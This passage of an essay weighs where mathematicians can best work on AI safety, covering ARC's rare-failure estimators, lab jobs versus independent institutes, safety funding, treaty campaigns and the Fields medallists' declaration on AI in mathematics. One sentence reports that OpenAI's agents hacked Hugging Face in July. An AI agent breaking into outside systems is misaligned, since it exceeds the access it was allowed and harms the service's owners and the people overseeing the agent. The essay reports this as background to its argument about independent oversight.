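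Theory might help most by giving the agents better things to measure. If ARC could calculate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, including on inputs that no tester had thought of, agents could work on lowering that number just as they lowered the other ten. ARC's public contest already does this for one small piece of mathematics, where anyone can try to improve the score, with or without an AI. ARC is also hiring an engineer to automate as much of its technical work as possible. On this view, people would supply the definitions and machines would do most of the rest, so the subject would need fewer mathematicians than it once did, but they would have to be very good.

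### Whether the theory would also speed up AI

A theory that explains neural networks could also help companies build more powerful ones. One reader told Kumar that a full understanding of singular learning theory might lead to training methods that find good solutions faster. Another replied that theory has barely affected deep learning in twenty years. He made an exception for muP, a set of rules that lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings on a much larger one.

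ARC's estimator is a good test of the worry. For now a frontier lab would gain nothing from it, because it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training in Wu and colleagues' small experiment. But each step of ordinary training uses a limited sample of examples to estimate how to change the weights. If ARC proved its matching sampling principle and extended its estimators to trained networks and real data, labs might get better estimates for the same amount of arithmetic. Further success by ARC could therefore make its work more useful to people who only want a more capable model.

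Safety would probably still gain more. Sampling already works well for estimating average performance. With 10,000 examples, a developer can estimate an average to within about 1% of the typical spread between examples. Sampling works badly for rare failures, so a replacement would help most with those, which matter far more to safety than to a model's average score.

That argument applies to ARC's estimator and may not apply to other theories. A better account of how networks learn in stages, for example, could be as useful for making a model capable as for making it honest. Authors would have to judge each such result before publishing it. MAISI's plan to publish lecture notes and blog posts quickly leaves little time for that, and every frontier lab can read a useful training method once it is online.

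## Where mathematicians should put their effort

MAISI is only one option for a mathematician who shares Tsimerman's fears. A professor with a free semester could join a lab or an institute outside the labs, campaign to slow AI down, or try to protect mathematics from the AI companies, as 25 Fields medallists have publicly done.

### Inside a frontier lab

In July Tsimerman thought that a machine-learning lab was the best place for him to work on AI safety. The main argument for this is that the labs have unreleased models, enough computing power to experiment on them, and engineers who know what went wrong in the last training run. Anthropic's staff, for example, could study the internals of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Lab employees who find something worrying can also argue for delaying a release, usually before outsiders know about the model.

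Labs also pay very well. Anthropic's residency for senior researchers pays at a rate of $350,000–500,000 a year. Applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Publications on machine learning and experience with large shared codebases help but aren't required, so a number theorist could apply. Thirty people at that rate would cost $5.25–7.5 million for half a year, so MAISI could match the pay for one semester out of its first US$10 million, but not for two. Matching the labs' computing power and access to unreleased models would be much harder.

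How much the access matters depends on the problem. ARC's researchers are stuck on a network with 432 weights, which any laptop can run. Nobody needs a frontier model to find out how long FairBot's proofs have to be or to look for a better debate protocol. Following the learning coefficient of a very large model through training does require a company's cooperation. Some companies let anyone download the weights of finished models, and Shone and Dunlap studied one of these, from Meta's Llama series.

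When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, it said it wanted to support "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". Most of the mathematics a newcomer could start on in January is of this kind.

Mathematicians who take a job at an AI lab give up some independence. The company has a say in what its employees publish, and full-time staff at Anthropic receive shares as part of their pay. Some evidence suggests that publishing from inside is not too difficult. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have joined its fellowship for safety researchers since early 2025, and that over 65% of them have published work from it. That work includes TASTE, the study with the unflattering finding that AI models were poor judges of safety proposals.

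That still leaves up to a third of the fellows with nothing published. Many of their projects may have failed or be unfinished, but we can't tell from a percentage whether the company held back a few awkward results, which would be the ones that mattered. Permanent employees may also know more of the company's secrets than fellows do, and have more to lose.

### An independent institute, and who pays for it

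Researchers at MAISI or RESI can call a lab's safety plan inadequate without asking the lab first. They can work on problems that will never help a product, and publish when they choose. Outsiders are also more believable when something goes wrong. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. But OpenAI chose whom to invite, and a group that hopes to be invited again has a reason to soften its criticism.

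Besides MAISI, mathematicians could go to MATS, which is also independent. Its *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a residency of 6 to 24 months in London, Berkeley or Washington, with no preset limit on computing power. It takes up to 30 people a year, about as many as MAISI plans to host in one semester. Advisers review each resident's progress roughly every 12 weeks, but residents control their research direction. Academics on sabbatical can ask to attend part-time. A year or two is probably better than a semester for someone new to AI safety. But MAISI can offer the company of up to 30 other mathematicians, which may matter more to a geometer than extra computing power.

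Independence from the labs is less secure if the money comes from people who own them. Coefficient Giving, which funds both MAISI and Redwood, is "a favorite of Anthropic executives" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public, which would let their founders and staff turn their shares into donations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donating 10% of that each year would amount to $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, puts annual giving at around $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

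Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. If she is right, a crash in AI shares would also take away the money for independent scrutiny.

So far this is more a forecast than a description. Berger (2026) announced in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre for research on philanthropy, Tuna said that other donors had supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total. That is about a fifth, and some of those donors may not have made their money in AI. Coefficient expects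 to give away $2 billion in 2026. MAISI's grant is half a percent of that, so Coefficient could pay for it many times over without any new donors.

But the balance could change quickly. If Coefficient distributed a tenth of the $40 billion on top of its present $2 billion, its annual budget would be $6 billion, two thirds of it from AI fortunes. If AI shares then halved and those donors halved their giving, the budget would fall by a third. The tenth is a made-up figure. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has basically no idea how much will come, because each prospective Anthropic donor will decide individually. He also denied that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation".

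A conflict of interest is probably a bigger worry than a crash. Evidence from MAISI's visitors could strengthen the case for a treaty, and a treaty could sharply reduce the value of AI companies. Donors who still held shares would then be paying for research that made them poorer. They might well accept this, since people who give to AI safety presumably want to hear about dangers. They could also sell their shares after a listing, and money they had already moved elsewhere would not depend on the companies' success. Even so, an institute that relies on one funder will be tempted to guess what that funder's donors would like.

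MAISI could reduce the temptation by finding several funders with different interests. It would have to check where their money comes from, because even the British government's fund for independent alignment research has taken money from OpenAI.

### Slowing AI down

Tsimerman admits that a treaty would probably do more than better theory, especially in the short term, which raises the awkward question of why he isn't campaigning for one full-time. According to Gowers, his answer is that "we need all hands on deck".

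There is a stronger argument for his choice. A treaty can be far more valuable than a theory and still be a worse use of a mathematician's time, because what counts is how much difference the mathematician makes. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and a good theory would cut it by 1. Thirty professors who campaign for a semester might raise the chance of a treaty by 1 in 10,000, while the same thirty working on theory might raise its chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The expected cuts in risk, in percentage points, are

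$$5\times\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}=0.0005 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times\tfrac{1}{1{,}000}=0.001,$$

so theory comes out ahead by a factor of two. If the professors were as good at moving governments as at finding theories, campaigning would win by a factor of five. These numbers are made up, and the answer depends almost entirely on the professors' influence, about which very little is known.

Tsimerman has at least supported the cause in public. In July he welcomed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People can support developing these tools without wanting to stop AI development now, so the proposal is easier to support than a treaty that would halt development, though it would also do less by itself.

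Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse, on September 16. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they express "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, invites other mathematicians to add their names. He argues that mathematicians can see how fast AI is improving more clearly than most scientists can, and without relying on AI companies.

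He is right about the speed of AI progress. Expert mathematicians can read a proof and judge how hard it was to find without relying on a press release, so they are unusually well placed to rebut the suspicion that the companies are exaggerating. This doesn't make them experts on whether a fast-improving AI would kill anyone, or on how to get rival governments to keep an agreement.

They might be able to help countries verify such an agreement. Countries that promised to limit AI training would want to check on each other without revealing what their own data centres were doing. The technique Goldwasser co-invented for proving a claim without revealing anything else might be adapted to claims about computer chips. A slowdown would also help theorists, since their biggest problem is that superintelligence may arrive before they have proved their theorems.

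### Defending mathematics

On September 8, the day news of MAISI's launch appeared, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit. It was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Terence Tao, one of the 25, invited others to sign (Tao, 2026). More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

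The medallists object to AI companies racing to solve famous problems as a show of strength. They regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground". They also describe what is happening to mathematics as part of a wider misalignment affecting other professions and society as a whole. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that another group of mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics the same week, although they had started planning it before the Navier–Stokes news.

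Tao's signature attracted attention because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared a few months earlier in an OpenAI promotional video, which he now calls "that infamous advertisement". He thinks the companies are increasingly racing to build powerful, autonomous systems whether or not society benefits.

Tsimerman didn't sign. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) listed the original 25 signatories, who include all four medallists of 2010 and all four of 2022, but only Yu Deng from 2026. Six days later Gowers still described Tsimerman as not having signed. Tsimerman's exact reasons aren't known. He had also disagreed with the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians about AI, and discussed his disagreement on the podcast TOE in August.

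Gowers, another medallist, explained his own refusal at length. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, starts with a story that supports the declaration. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, which says that two positive whole cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on:

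| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| Next gaps | 6, 6 |

The last row is constant, and he found that this happens with any power. If you start with $n$th powers and take gaps $n$ times, you reach $n! = n\times(n-1)\times\dots\times1$, which is 6 for cubes. This did not help him with Fermat, but when he was later taught about such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. The medallists also say that people learn from problems they fail to solve.

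The story also contains a partial answer to them. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that, so he learned just as much. People can still think about a problem for themselves after a person or a machine has solved it. But AI takes away professionals' chance to be first, along with the jobs and prizes that come with it. That is a serious loss, though universities could make up for some of it by rewarding other things.

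His main disagreement is about what mathematics is for. In an essay 25 years ago he described a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, to those who want to understand and value problems because they help. He worries that the declaration treats the second attitude as right and the temperament of a large share of mathematicians, himself included, as wrong. He adds that his own attitude is beautifully put in a post Tsimerman wrote in an exchange with Daniel Litt. Tsimerman wrote the post months before the declaration, so it isn't a reply, but his absence from the list of signatories is unsurprising given that he says mathematicians "just want to win" and the declaration calls problem-solving a mere proxy.

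Gowers agrees with the signers that mathematics faces a crisis and says he isn't joining an opposing camp. He fears that mathematicians will become bitterly divided.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was less conciliatory. In a response published by Proofs and Prompts, he predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, even though its proof takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He argues that it may likewise take "a village" to interpret what an AI produces. His employer benefits if people believe this, though the history is accurate. But the people who wrote those thousands of pages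 understood their own parts as they went along, whereas the people interpreting an AI's proof have to start from nothing, and somebody has to pay them to do it.

In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that universities give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the sort of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. Mathematicians call a proof motivated when a reader can see why anyone would think of each step. This would help MAISI's younger visitors too, since many of the best lecture notes and blog posts would count as motivated explanations.

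The German magazine Spektrum reported that Tsimerman's decision to leave mathematics brought him harsh criticism. Peter Woit was more detached. He had never been interested in the problem-solving kind of mathematics, and he had no idea whether Tsimerman was right that people would soon be unable to compete with AI at it. He also thought Tsimerman's situation made him a very special case. Tsimerman gave up mathematics competitions after his perfect score in 2004 because it seemed best to stop at the top, and a Fields Medal put him in much the same position.

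If Woit is right, Tsimerman's example is a poor guide for other people. He had already won the largest prize in his field, and he could take leave from a senior post. A 32-year-old with a good theorem half finished would give up more and risk much more by leaving. This is a reason not to copy his career, but it doesn't affect his argument about the danger.

### Which choices rule out others

A lab job rules out some kinds of public protest. The signers of the Royal Society letter state that "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." Tao supports the letter and belongs to the society, but he wasn't eligible to sign because he has collaborated with the AI industry, so an OpenAI employee would certainly be ineligible too. MAISI's visitors might be borderline cases, because they will work with people who build frontier models.

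Gowers evidently felt the same pressure. Before criticising the declaration, he said that OpenAI had never paid him, though it gives him free use of its best models and sometimes lets him try new ones a few days early. He admitted it was perhaps naive to hope that readers would then judge what he wrote on its merits.

The 1,100 employees showed that people can work at a lab and still want to slow AI down. Their letter is persuasive because they could lose money if governments slowed their companies down, so they are unlikely to be asking out of self-interest. The Royal Society's letter is persuasive because the Fellows have no stake in the companies and can't be accused of advertising for them. Both letters are useful, but nobody can honestly sign both, since lab employees do have a stake.

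Defending mathematics and working on AI safety conflict less than the quarrel over the declaration suggests. Tao supports both causes, signing the declaration takes a few minutes, and the medallists connect their complaint to the wider problem of alignment. But the two causes do compete for mathematicians. Cohen describes the frontier companies as "raiding universities", and every strong mathematician who leaves for San Francisco makes it harder to keep a human mathematical community going. If AI will soon be better at research than any mathematician, as Tsimerman forecasts, training more students to compete with it makes little sense, although training them to understand and explain its results still might.

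Theoretical work and a slowdown in AI development complement each other, and most professors could work on theory while signing letters in support of a slowdown. The harder decision is whether to do the theory inside or outside a lab. Problems that require an unreleased model may have to be studied inside one. For other problems, it seems wiser to start outside, because a mathematician can move from an institute to a lab within weeks, but one who has worked for a lab and still owns its shares can't easily become an independent witness again.
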